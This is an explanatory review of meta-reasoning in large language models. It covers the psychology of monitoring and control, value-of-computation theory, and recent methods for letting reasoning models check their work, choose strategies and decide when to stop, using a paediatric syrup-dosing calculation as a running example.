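# Meta-reasoning in large language models: checking, correcting and explaining their own reasoning

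## What meta-reasoning is and how it differs from metacognition

Meta-reasoning is the monitoring and control of reasoning. It involves judging how a line of thought is going and deciding on that basis whether to continue, change method, stop or ask for help. Psychologists study it in people who solve puzzles or design bridges. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have studied a closely related process in programs that must ration their own computing time. In the past few years, people have also applied the term to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the newer ones write out long stretches of working before they answer and sometimes revise it. Anyone who hopes to use that working to check or correct an answer, or to justify a decision in a hospital or a bank, has to know what sort of monitoring and control went into it.

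A dosing problem illustrates the terms. A child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The syrup contains 120 mg of the drug per 5 ml. How much syrup should the child get?

1. The dose is 18 × 15 = 270 mg.
2. The syrup holds 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg per ml.
3. The volume is 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25 ml.

In a faulty chain, step 1 is the same, but step 2 gives the syrup's strength as 120 mg per ml, and step 3 divides 270 by 120 to get 2.25 ml. That volume contains 54 mg, a fifth of what the child needs. The division is correct, so a check on the arithmetic alone would miss the error.

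All these steps, right or wrong, belong to the object level, which is the reasoning about the problem itself. The meta level consists of the processes that assess and steer that reasoning. A nurse who thinks 2.25 ml is oddly little for a child of that size is monitoring. When she rereads the label on the bottle, she is exercising control. Either can occur without the other. She may doubt the dose but give the syrup anyway because the ward is busy, or she may reread every label as a matter of routine.

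The two levels come from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who worked on memory. According to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), they divided cognition into an object level and a meta level. In their account, the meta level receives feedback on current activity from the object level, sends commands back, and contains a dynamic model of the object level, a kind of running simulation. The nurse can find 2.25 ml suspicious only because she has such a model, in this case some idea of what a sound calculation would yield.

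### From first impression to final answer

In their 2017 review article *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson extended this scheme from memory to reasoning, which takes longer and can go wrong in more places. They described a series of judgements made while solving a problem and linked control decisions to them.

| Judgement | When it arises | Control decision | In the dosing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
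| Initial judgement of solvability | Before any attempt | Try, give up or seek help | Are the weight, the dose and the strength all there? |
| Feeling of rightness | With the first answer that comes to mind | Give that answer or reconsider it | 2.25 ml comes quickly and seems fine |
| Intermediate confidence | During longer work, for each candidate answer | Give the current answer, go on or try another strategy | Would it be safer to count in 5 ml spoonfuls? |
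| Feeling of error | After a mistake | Possibly rethink; the link is unproven | Something is off about so small a volume |
| Final confidence | With the chosen answer | Give it, say "don't know" or seek help | Fill the syringe or ring the pharmacist |

The link between judgement and decision is best documented for the feeling of rightness. In the two-response procedure, people give the first answer that occurs to them, rate how right it feels, and then take time to reconsider. They seldom change an answer that feels strongly right, and they reconsider longer and change more often as the feeling weakens. People also accept lower confidence the longer they work. Early on they usually offer an answer only when their confidence is high, but their final confidence can fall as low as 20%, even in experiments that allowed them to answer "I don't know".

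The feeling of error is less well understood. People report more of it after wrong answers than after right ones, so they seem able to notice some of their mistakes. But the experiments gave them no chance to correct their answers, so it is not yet known whether the feeling prompts people to rethink. It is also unclear whether the feeling of error is anything more than a very weak feeling of rightness. People who have given up on a problem make one further judgement, about whether it can be solved after all, perhaps by someone else. Ackerman and Thompson suppose that the decision to seek help depends on this judgement.

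People cannot directly inspect the quality of their own reasoning, so they infer it from cues. The most common cue is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. In an experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe, participants were more likely to judge a proposed solution correct when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300, whether or not it was right. Similarly, people expect a pronounceable anagram such as HIWEN to be easier to solve than an unpronounceable one such as HNWEI, but it is harder. Familiar subject matter also raises confidence, though it can lower performance by letting background knowledge interfere with the logic.

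In *Metacognition*, Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi call fluency a rather valid cue for success overall, but it often misleads on hard problems. A companion chapter, Ackerman and Thompson's *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy may be zero on challenging tasks. In the dosing problem, for example, the faulty chain skips a conversion, so it is shorter and smoother than the correct one, and a reasoner who judges by ease would trust it more.

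A mistaken judgement then leads to mistaken control decisions. Fiedler and colleagues recount a memory experiment by Metcalfe and Finn, in which participants studied half of a list of word pairs once and the other half three times, then swapped, so that they studied every pair four times. They recalled both halves equally well, but they felt less sure of the pairs they had seen only once in the first round, and they chose what to study again based on that feeling. This matters for anyone building a checking process, because even an excellent procedure for revising doubtful answers does nothing for a wrong answer that raises no doubt.

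### The wider term and the narrower one

In psychology, meta-reasoning is one part of metacognition. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of any cognitive process, including memory, learning and reasoning. Fiedler and colleagues state that it covers both meta-memory and meta-reasoning. Suppose the nurse recalls the figure of 15 mg/kg. Her sense that she has remembered it correctly is meta-memory, and her doubt about the strength of the syrup in step 2 is meta-reasoning.

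The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of error may not fix the other. Looking up the drug in a formulary shows whether 15 mg/kg is right but doesn't correct a misread label. The cues that affect confidence also differ somewhat. Large print makes people more confident that they will remember a word, but in a study of misleading mathematics problems, font legibility affected neither the feeling of rightness nor final confidence.

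Artificial intelligence has a separate tradition of research on metareasoning, usually written without the hyphen. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance in Generative AI* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) traces it to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald around 1990 on valuing computation, accounting for the resources it uses, and controlling it when those resources are limited. Metareasoning here means choosing which computation to run next, or whether to stop computing and act. The choice depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in a decision from further computation, minus a penalty for the time and resources used. A chess program metareasons in this sense when it searches one move more deeply and abandons another. It can do this without being aware of its computations or producing any report on them.

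The two traditions use the word "meta-reasoning" for slightly different subjects. Some authors treat it as an activity that happens in practice, and others treat it as an object to model or formalise. IEAI's *Thinking about Thinking* cites Russell and Wefald alongside Ackerman and Thompson to illustrate the resulting confusion.

Another usage, which cuts across both of these, reserves "metacognition" for what a thinker knows about its own thinking and "meta-reasoning" for the regulation of that thinking. This is close to the definition given by the child psychologist John Flavell, who coined "metacognition" in the 1970s and defined it, by analogy with metalanguage, as "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena", which makes it a kind of self-knowledge. But under this division, monitoring does not clearly belong to either term. A reader told that a system "has metacognition" cannot tell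 whether the system does anything with what it detects. The psychologists' usage avoids this problem because both terms include monitoring and control, and differ only in the range of processes they cover.

### What a language model writes before it answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the question *x* and the tokens already written it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again:

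*y*ₜ ~ *p*( · | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The text between the question and the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. As Johnson, Karimi and colleagues explain in *Imagining and building wise machines*, these intermediate steps enter the model's context window, the stretch of text the model can draw on, and so influence what it writes next. Once "120 mg per ml" appears in the trace, it affects every later token. A later sentence such as "the label gives the amount per 5 ml" can then lead the model to correct the calculation. The same network writes both the object-level step and the meta-level comment on it, and both appear in the same trace. In an ordinary language model, Nelson and Narens's levels therefore describe what different pieces of text do, and no separate part of the machine corresponds to the meta level.

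Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. The simplest training procedure rewards traces that end in a correct answer, making similar traces more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that such models often show reflective behaviour, and that this behaviour is associated with higher accuracy. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) offer one account of what this training adds in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. They want models to learn the reasoning needed to arrive at a chain of thought as well as the chain itself, and they propose training models on written-out records of a search, then using reinforcement learning.

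A longer reasoning trace is not always better controlled. *Meta-R1* (2025) observes that reasoning models frequently produce redundant, erroneous or unproductive steps, and proposes adding a separation these models lack, between solving a problem and supervising the work. An object-level module works on the problem, while a meta-level module assesses its difficulty, plans the approach, intervenes as the work proceeds, and decides when the result is good enough to stop.

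A readable trace must meet further requirements to count as a good explanation in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to a given audience. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes several. The two most relevant here are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the decision. Truthfulness, or agreement with the facts, is a separate requirement. Suppose a model met this exercise in training, produces 11.25 ml from memory and writes the three steps around it. The steps are true and persuasive, but they did not produce the answer, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The faulty chain may well be more faithful. If 2.25 ml really did come from taking 120 mg as the content of a millilitre, the chain shows a pharmacist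 exactly where the error is.

### What papers on language models call meta-reasoning

Researchers who study language models have borrowed the terms "metacognition" and "meta-reasoning" from psychology without their definitions. Liu and colleagues find no clear account of what metacognition means for a language model, and they note that researchers often use the term for simply reflecting on an output and then revising it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers lack a shared vocabulary for diagnosing where reasoning fails. Its own framework uses "meta-cognitive controls" for whatever selects, monitors and adapts strategies. "Meta-reasoning" is no better defined. *Meta-Reasoning* (2023) uses the term for rewriting a question into symbols so that its general form stands out, which involves no monitoring.

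For Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models*, the word means choosing a method. Their prompt gives the model descriptions of seven prompting techniques, among them Chain-of-Thoughts, which breaks a problem into successive steps, and Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores several paths. The model *M* scores each technique for the question at hand,

*s*ᵢ = *M*(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᴹᴿ ‖ *x*),

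where *p*ᵢ is the description of technique *i*, *p*ᴹᴿ the meta-reasoning prompt and *x* the question. It then solves the problem with the highest scorer. Asked to make 24 out of 1, 2, 4 and 7, it gave Tree-of-Thoughts six points out of seven and the linear Chain-of-Thoughts three.

On seven benchmarks, GPT-4 with this selector had the best average, though it came first on none and second on four. Gao and colleagues report that average as 0.772, but the seven scores beside it average 0.731. Tree-of-Thoughts, the runner-up, averages 0.695 when calculated the same way, so GPT-4 with the selector still ranks first. With the weaker GPT-3.5, using a single technique for everything did better than selecting. Both models are long out of date, but the selector is still of interest because it does so little. It makes one control decision before the work starts and does not check the work afterward.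 For the dosing problem, it would sensibly choose to go step by step, but step 2 could still go wrong.

*Meta-Reasoner*, by Sui, He and colleagues, adapts the strategy while the model is still reasoning. It uses a contextual multi-armed bandit, a learning rule that tries options and comes to favour those that worked well in similar situations. This is closer to the psychological sense, since the state of the reasoning now affects the choice of strategy.

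A benchmark by Zeng and colleagues uses "meta-reasoning" in yet another sense. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model receives a solution and has to judge whether it is correct, identify the step that may be wrong and explain why. This skill is useful and easy to score, but it is still some way from regulating one's own reasoning. Someone who gives a model the chain that ends in 2.25 ml and asks it to find the mistake has already done part of the meta-level work by deciding that the chain needs checking. A model in the middle of its own chain gets no such instruction, and the chain reads smoothly. The grader also reads the label fresh, while the model that wrote the chain has already taken 120 mg for the content of one millilitre and may do so again on a second look. Grading a solution also doesn't, by itself, revise the faulty step or lead anyone to call the pharmacist.

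Ma, Yuan and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*. They note that most earlier research prompted models to find mistakes in reasoning chains, and few studies examined whether a model is aware of errors in its own steps. They look for that awareness in measures such as perplexity, which is high when a model assigned low probability to the text it wrote. A designer can also add a grader to a loop, so that a bad grade sends the chain back for another attempt. The system then has both monitoring and control, even if no single component does.

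*LLMs Need a Bayesian Meta-Reasoning Framework for More Robust and Generalizable Reasoning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "meta-reasoning" to mean the whole loop. Its framework combines self-awareness, monitoring, evaluation, regulation and what the paper calls meta-reflection, so that a model can refine its reasoning strategies and apply them to new kinds of task. The framework draws on the same psychology as Ackerman and Thompson, including dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation.

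A Bayesian system holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them in the light of evidence. An illustration with invented numbers shows what that could mean for the syrup. Let the probability that step 2 has the strength right be 90% at the outset. Suppose that a volume under 3 ml turns up in 5% of correct calculations for a child of this size and in 50% of calculations with a misread label. After the result of 2.25 ml, the probability that step 2 is right becomes

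(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

The revised probability is now below 80%, which triggers a rule that sends the system back to the label. Revising the probability is monitoring, and applying the rule is control. The result depends on the 5% and 50% estimates, so if those are poor, the system could make the wrong decision even though its arithmetic is correct.

Yan and colleagues' position paper argues for a direction of research, but only experiments can show whether a language model can run such a loop. Another position paper, *Agentic AI systems should be making Bayes-consistent decisions*, describes the usefulness and feasibility of Bayesian methods inside a language model as unclear. It recommends using them instead in the control layer, the part of a system that decides which tool to call, which expert to consult or how much effort to spend. Ordinary code could then do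 the calculation above, with the language model supplying some of the inputs. This looks like the safer design for high-stakes work, if only because an auditor can read the decision rule.

### Regulation, or only its wording

Suppose a model's reasoning trace reaches 2.25 ml, continues with "Wait, let me check the label", and ends at 11.25 ml. People disagree about whether the model has monitored its reasoning.

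One answer is to define metacognition by its function. Ji and colleagues define it in AI systems as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and they expressly leave out conscious introspection. On this view, a process counts as regulation if it regulates the system's activity, even without insight. Ackerman and Thompson similarly compare human monitoring to a thermostat. Developmental psychology lends the view some support. The OECS describes 20-month-old children who turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was, well before they could talk about their own minds. Ji and colleagues still count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control, so a confidence score that feeds into nothing does not qualify.

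Sceptics reply that people often stop and check themselves in writing, so a model trained on that writing will produce the same phrases whether or not it checks anything. Johnson and colleagues call the metacognition of current models rudimentary, and their explanation of the prompt "could you be wrong?" fits the sceptics' view. They say the prompt leads the model to material in its training data about possible errors and biases. Reinforcement learning might have made the phrases useful for checking, but *Beyond Markovian* argues that conventional reinforcement learning gives a model no incentive for reflective exploration, and that it remains unclear whether reflection will emerge from such training or why it would help.

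Some researchers make nearly the opposite complaint. *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models* (2025) describes rules that stop a trace once confidence is high enough as efficient but lacking "genuine language-level meta-cognition". A functionalist would accept such a rule if it stopped the trace at the right moments. An older debate about people and animals underlies this disagreement. Some hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only when the thinker explicitly judges itself to be uncertain, while others allow that a feeling of uncertainty can be enough.

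The findings so far do not settle the question. Liu and colleagues list some studies in which models' behaviour resembles metacognition, and others which conclude that models are far from giving metacognitively effective confidence judgements. Evidence that confidence drives a model's behaviour would support the functional view, but an experiment for which the two sides predict different results would be a better test.

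Researchers studying animals faced the same difficulty. Monkeys and rats that declined hard trials seemed to be monitoring their own uncertainty, but computer simulations then reproduced the pattern with simple learning from rewards. Experimenters then separated a primary task, on which they could measure accuracy, from a secondary response that the animal could use to regulate its performance on that task.

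The dosing problem allows a similar design. An experimenter writes the trace through step 2 in two versions, one with the correct 24 mg per ml and one with the incorrect 120, and has the model continue each version several hundred times. If "wait, let me check" appears equally often after both, it is a habit of style. If it appears mostly after the faulty step, something in the model responds to the error. The experimenter then replaces the phrase with a neutral remark of the same length. If the answers still change to 11.25 ml as often as before, the phrase did not cause the correction. A planted error is not quite the model's own, for the same reason that grading differs from self-regulation, so the experiment also needs traces in which the model misread the label on its own. Checking is useful only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

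Fleig-Goldstein, cited by Liu and colleagues, proposes a harder test. When a task's constraints change so that the old strategy would give worse results, the model must switch strategies to keep up its performance. Stock phrases would do little to help it pass. A model that passed all these tests would still not satisfy someone who thinks metacognition requires an explicit judgement about one's own mind. But that person would have to grant that the checking works, which is what a hospital needs to know before using the model in patient care.

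## Choosing how to reason and when to stop

Producing an answer and checking it both take time and money. A nurse or model working out a dose has to choose a method, decide how much effort the problem deserves and decide when to stop. The value of computation, which is the gain from further thinking minus the time and money spent on it, is a single measure for all three decisions.

### What another pass is worth

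Suppose a model gains 10 units for a right answer and loses 0.5 units for each pass it makes over a problem. If it answers at once, it is right 70% of the time. One pass raises this to 78%, which adds 0.8 units on average, for a net gain of 0.3. A second pass raises it to 80%, which adds only 0.2 units, for a net loss of 0.3. The model should therefore make one pass and then answer.

Whether the model should continue depends on the value assigned to a correct answer. If a correct answer were worth 100 units, the second pass would gain 2 units against the same penalty of 0.5, so the model should continue. Someone has to choose this value, and one that suits a shopping assistant will make a drug-dosing system stop too soon.

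Russell and Wefald gave the idea its standard form in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ maxₐ′ E(*U*(*a*′) | *b*′) − maxₐ E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) ] − cost(*c*).

Here *b* is what the reasoner believes now, *b*′ is what it will believe after the computation *c*, and *U*(*a*) is how good the outcome of action *a* would be. The first term inside the brackets is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, and the second is the expected utility of the best action before it. If no computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop and act.

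The formula compares best actions, so a computation that cannot change the decision has no value, even if it yields a lot of information. In the Bayesian check on the syrup, the system starts out 90% sure of the strength and rereads the label if its confidence falls below 80%. Suppose a right dose is worth 10 units and a wrong one nothing, and rereading the label always leads to the right dose but subtracts 2 units. Giving the dose straight away is then worth 9 units on average and rereading first is worth 8, so the system gives the dose.

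One possible check leaves the system either 85% or 95% sure, with equal probability. The system gives the dose in both cases, so the average worth is still 9 and any effort spent on the check is wasted. Another check is whether the volume is oddly small. In about one case in ten this lowers the probability to 47%, and in the rest it raises it to about 94%. In the doubtful cases the system rereads the label and gets 8 units instead of fewer than 5. This raises the average from 9 to 9.31, so the check is worth making if the effort it takes is valued at less than 0.31 units. By the same reasoning, a long passage of reflection that could only confirm the first answer is wasted effort.

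Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman worked on the same idea in parallel. Their 1989 paper, *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, uses the expected value of computation to control how much effort a program applies to a problem, or to part of one, before it acts or turns to something else. The program must decide this with only an incomplete description of how well its own methods perform. The researchers applied the techniques in a high-stakes medical domain, which suits the theory well because a better diagnosis can arrive too late to help.

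### Why the value has to be estimated

The rule in the first example considers only the next pass and stops if the gain from that pass is smaller than the penalty for running it. Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations* (2018), call this the meta-greedy policy. It is optimal when every computation brings less than the one before, and otherwise it stops too early. Suppose a third pass would reach the label and raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90%. The second and third passes together would gain 1.2 units for a penalty of 1.0, but the rule stops before the second pass because that pass alone gains less than its penalty. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who runs tornado simulations to decide which cities to evacuate. One simulation may never give her enough confidence to leave a city alone, while two or more could.

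Looking further ahead would solve this, but it would take more computation. Russell and Wefald's full definition assumes that the reasoner continues optimally after the next step. The value of that step then depends on the best choice at every later step, for every result the earlier ones might produce. A computer can work through all the cases in a toy problem, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible continuations of only three tokens. The reasoner also has to account for the computation it uses to choose a step.

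Researchers therefore approximate the gain from further computation. Callaway and colleagues' method combines the gain from deciding after just one more computation with the gain from learning everything relevant. The true gain lies between the two, provided that decisions do not get worse with more thinking. The method then subtracts a penalty for the computation and learns from practice how much weight to give each part. On a task that allowed up to 29 computations before a yes-or-no prediction, it came within 5.2% of the optimum and beat the meta-greedy policy by 20% on average. On a task of finding the best of several options with unknown payoffs, it scored 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the optimum, 0.60 for the meta-greedy policy and 0.20 for a policy that always deliberated as long as it could.

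That last figure is a reason not to use up a budget just because it is available. But these toy problems included exact probabilities for what each computation would reveal. Nobody has those probabilities for a language model's next paragraph, so the methods that follow use cruder substitutes.

### Picking a method from a list

The 2024 prompt by Gao and colleagues is the simplest substitute. It has the model rate seven techniques and use the one with the highest score. It also tells the model to assess the problem's difficulty without underestimating it and to anticipate mistakes in the selection. The rating does not account for the number of model calls a technique needs, which can range from one to dozens, so the chosen technique may suit the problem but not be worth the extra computation.

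With GPT-4, the potential gain from choosing a technique varied by task. On a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, all seven techniques scored between 91% and 94%, so even a perfect selector could gain almost nothing. In the Game of 24, Tree-of-Thoughts solved 41% of the puzzles and no other technique solved more than 17%. The selector solved 31%, presumably because it gave some puzzles to a weaker technique. It chose between techniques using descriptions taken from the abstracts of the papers that introduced them, which are not impartial sources.

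A bad choice of approach at the start may be hard to undo. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite work by Luo and colleagues in which models that committed early to a poor approach lost nearly 20% in performance and seldom recovered, even when they checked their work afterwards. Oh and Gobet propose that a model judge a problem's difficulty and select a strategy before it starts writing, then use the outcome to improve later judgements. They describe related research that treats how people choose a strategy as a value-of-computation problem, in which people learn from experience which strategies suit which tasks. Their own framework is theoretical, and they have not tested it on a model.

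With Gao's prompt, the model itself regulates its reasoning, but only because a person wrote a prompt that demands a choice.

### Charging for tokens in training

De Sabbata and colleagues build the cost of thinking into training. They give a reasoning trace *z*, written for a question *x* whose right answer is *y*, the reward

*R* = log *π*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log *π*(*y* | *x*) − *γ* · *l*(*z*).

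The model's probability of giving the right answer after writing the trace is *π*(*y* | *z*, *x*), and its probability of giving that answer immediately is *π*(*y* | *x*). The length of the trace in tokens is *l*(*z*), and *γ* is the penalty per token. For example, if *γ* is 0.01, a trace of 100 tokens has a penalty of 1. If the trace raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 80%, the gain is log 8 ≈ 2.08, or about 1.08 after the penalty. If it raises the probability from 90% to 95%, the gain is only about 0.05, or −0.95 after the penalty.

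Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. The model writes four traces for each question.
2. The program computes the reward of each trace and subtracts the average for that question.
3. It keeps the traces that did better than average and, where it can check the answers, may discard those that ended in a wrong one.
4. It fine-tunes the original model on the surviving traces and uses the result to write the next round.

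De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds on two small Llama models, using questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. They compared the results with those of STaR, an older method that runs a similar loop but keeps any trace that reaches the right answer, whatever its length.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
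| Llama-3.2-3B | With the token charge | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the token charge | 63.5% | 146 |

The token savings are 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so the cautious interpretation is that the shorter traces did not reduce accuracy. To test whether the models had learned to adapt the length of their reasoning or only to write less, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions each model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. Every method produced shorter reasoning on the easier questions, but the token penalty widened the difference. Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the same models did not usefully adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

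The reward differs from the theory in one respect. It depends on the proportional increase in the right answer's probability, so a trace that raises it from 0.1% to 1% gets the same reward as one that raises it from 10% to 100%. After the first trace, the model will still almost certainly answer wrongly. Under Russell and Wefald's definition, that trace has almost no value because it hardly changes what the model does.

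When the trained model answers a new question, nothing outside it controls how long it reasons, so it regulates itself more fully than a prompted model does. But it does not calculate the value of its next sentence, because the formula requires the right answer, which only the training program has. Training gives the model a habit suited to its training questions and to the penalty its trainers chose for longer reasoning. An auditor cannot inspect that habit as she could a written rule.

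### A controller outside the reasoning model

*Meta-R1* instead leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds a much smaller language model, the controller, to supervise it. In the tests, the reasoning models had 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the controllers had 1.5 or 3 billion. The procedure has three stages.

The controller starts by planning. It breaks the question into what is known, what must be found and which constraints apply. For the syrup, it would record the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the strength of 120 mg per 5 ml. It then rates the problem easy, medium or hard. The rating sets a limit on the number of steps and determines whether the reasoning is written as a full chain of thought, as a terse draft or not at all.

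In the second stage, the reasoning model works in chunks, and a program counts certain words in each. A high frequency of words such as "let" and "assume" triggers a check for factual errors. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" trigger a check for loops, stalled progress and needless changes of approach. If a set number of chunks passes without any check, the controller runs both. When the controller finds a fault, it writes advice, which the program forces into the trace by setting the probability of each of its tokens to 1. The reasoning model then continues from this advice.

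The third stage forces the reasoning model to stop once it has used up its steps. The program inserts a sentence saying that the thinking is finished, and the model must answer from its reasoning so far.

With the 3-billion-parameter controller, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 84.0% to 87.0% for the smaller reasoning model and from 87.4% to 89.5% for the larger. Token use fell by 31% and 24%, respectively. A good part of these gains comes from AIME 2024, a competition paper with only 30 problems. Training can achieve similar savings without a controller. S-GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to stop reasoning early, used fewer tokens than Meta-R1 on the smaller model and scored 84.7%.

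The tests that removed one stage at a time are more informative because they show which stages save tokens and which catch errors. On grade-school problems, the version with the 1.5-billion-parameter controller used 691 tokens per answer. Removing planning raised this to 983, and removing the forced stop raised it to 971, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing the checks on the running work reduced token use slightly, to 650, but lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.5%, close to the 94.2% of the reasoning model alone. Estimating difficulty and setting a limit therefore provide most of the token savings, but reducing errors requires checking the work as it proceeds.

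Word counts are a weak trigger for that monitoring. The faulty dosing chain has three short steps and no "wait", so it would probably not trigger the monitoring, and it would end before the periodic check. A builder could run a check before every answer, and the value of computation can help to justify the extra processing.

In Meta-R1, a separate controller model judges the reasoning model's work, and ordinary code enforces the limits. This helps in high-stakes use because the code can log when the controller intervened, what it advised and why the reasoning ended.

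### Training a model to predict its own performance

A controller needs to know how hard a problem is for the model that will work on it. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, an updated version of *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, train models to judge this for themselves. During training, the model attempts each question 16 times. In response to a separate prompt, it also predicts eight times what share of the attempts will succeed, how long a correct answer will be and which mathematical concepts it will use. The attempts supply the true values, so the only hand-made labels needed are the correct answers.

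The reward for a prediction is the average of three parts. The first is 0.01 raised to the power |*p* − *p̂*|, where *p* is the actual success rate and *p̂* the predicted one, so an error of 15 percentage points halves this part. The second is 1 if the predicted length is between those of the shortest and longest correct attempts, and 0 otherwise. The third is the share of predicted concepts that appeared more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

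Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept predicting that it would succeed more than 80% of the time, well above its true rate. With the added reward, its predictions fell during the first 80 training steps and then followed the actual results. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was also higher than under ordinary reinforcement learning, at 55.7% against 51.2% for this model and 49.5% against 42.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model. On one competition, the smaller model's score rose from 11.8% to 21.6%, a relative increase that the paper advertises as an 83% gain.

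Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's awareness of its own performance directly improves its reasoning. Their evidence is that accuracy rose more steeply with the prediction reward than with training steps. This is a correlation, and a model that is getting better at mathematics might well earn a higher prediction reward too. The comparison with ordinary training is stronger evidence that the extra reward helps, though it doesn't show how.

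In the faster variant of the method, the training program, rather than the model, acts on the model's predictions. It skips questions on which the model confidently predicts total success or total failure, and it cuts off attempts that run well past the predicted length. Training this way matched the accuracy of ordinary training 1.28 times faster. When Kim and colleagues fed the predicted concepts back to the model as hints for solving the problem, scores rose a little on four benchmarks and fell on two. So the model learned to monitor itself better, but there is little sign that it uses the predictions to control its own work.

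### Longer runs with 2026 models

The models in these experiments are small, and most of the problems can be solved in one session. Commercial systems in 2026 may make hundreds of model calls on a single task and have to choose what to do next after each batch of work. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied this choice in *Thinking Before Thinking*, using GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They divide each task between workers, which attempt or check parts of it, and a controller, which assigns the work in a repeating cycle.

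1. The controller updates a short written account of what the run has established so far.
2. It proposes several next steps, such as a fresh attempt, a repair or a check on one doubtful part. At this point it does not see the remaining budget, so that an expensive but promising idea can make the list.
3. It judges which proposal is worth its cost, given the calls that are left.
4. It sends the chosen work out, with only those earlier results that each worker needs, or stops and submits a result it already has.

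In Step 3, the controller is prompted to judge the value of computation qualitatively, without calculating it. The controller's calls use the same budget as the workers' calls, so the more it deliberates, the less budget is left for the workers.

Dahal and colleagues compared the structured controller with an agent that had the same workers and the same allowance of calls, but chose each action in a single call that included the whole history. The structured controller scored higher in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Its average lead was about 4 points on each benchmark, with allowances of 100 calls for reasoning problems and 1,200 for rebuilding computer programs. On the programming tasks with GPT-5.5, its rebuilt programs passed 71.5% of tests, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Opus 4.8, its lead over Anthropic's Claude Code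 was much smaller, at 67.2% to 65.5%.

The structured controller kept improving as the budget grew, while the simpler agent levelled off, but with a small budget the controller's overhead could make results worse. The two had equal numbers of calls but may have differed in tokens and running time. Because the designs differ in several ways, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the four steps, the short written account and the selective use of memory.

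As in Meta-R1, regulation happens outside the model call that does the task, but it is still part of the overall system, and a language model makes the judgements. For a single dosing calculation, the overhead would outweigh any benefit. A long review of a patient's records, with dozens of findings to reconcile, is closer to the tasks on which Dahal and colleagues found a benefit.

### Too much, too little and in the wrong place

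Without intervention, reasoning models often think too long about easy problems. The 14-billion-parameter model in the Meta-R1 tests used an average of 2,129 tokens per grade-school problem and got 94.2% right. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for length, it used 775 tokens, nearly two thirds fewer, and got 94.7% right.

On the harder AIME problems, the same penalty cut the average trace from 11,099 tokens to 7,950, and accuracy fell from 64.4% to 55.0%. With 30 problems, that is a difference of about three, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, it shows the danger of using a single token penalty for all problems, since one large enough to trim unnecessary reasoning on easy problems can also cut off useful reasoning on hard ones. Stopping when the model seems confident does not reliably help. DEER, a method of this kind, raised the smaller model's AIME score from 64.4% to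 70.0% but lowered the larger model's from 72.0% to 63.3%. The next section covers how to measure how far such confidence can be trusted.

Models can also give up early without any penalty. *Meta-R1* lists superficial attempts and frequent, unwarranted changes of strategy among the faults of current reasoning models. A model with these faults may produce a very long trace without following any one approach far enough to find out whether it works, so length alone is a poor sign of persistence.

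Dividing a fixed budget across several problems is harder still. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that language models cannot reason about how best to do this. They are poor at estimating how much further effort would help and at deciding when to persist or move on. Models can predict their own success better than chance, but their predictions do not improve as a task becomes familiar, and models trained for reasoning predict no better than others. Even when a model has useful information about difficulty, it often fails to adapt its behaviour.

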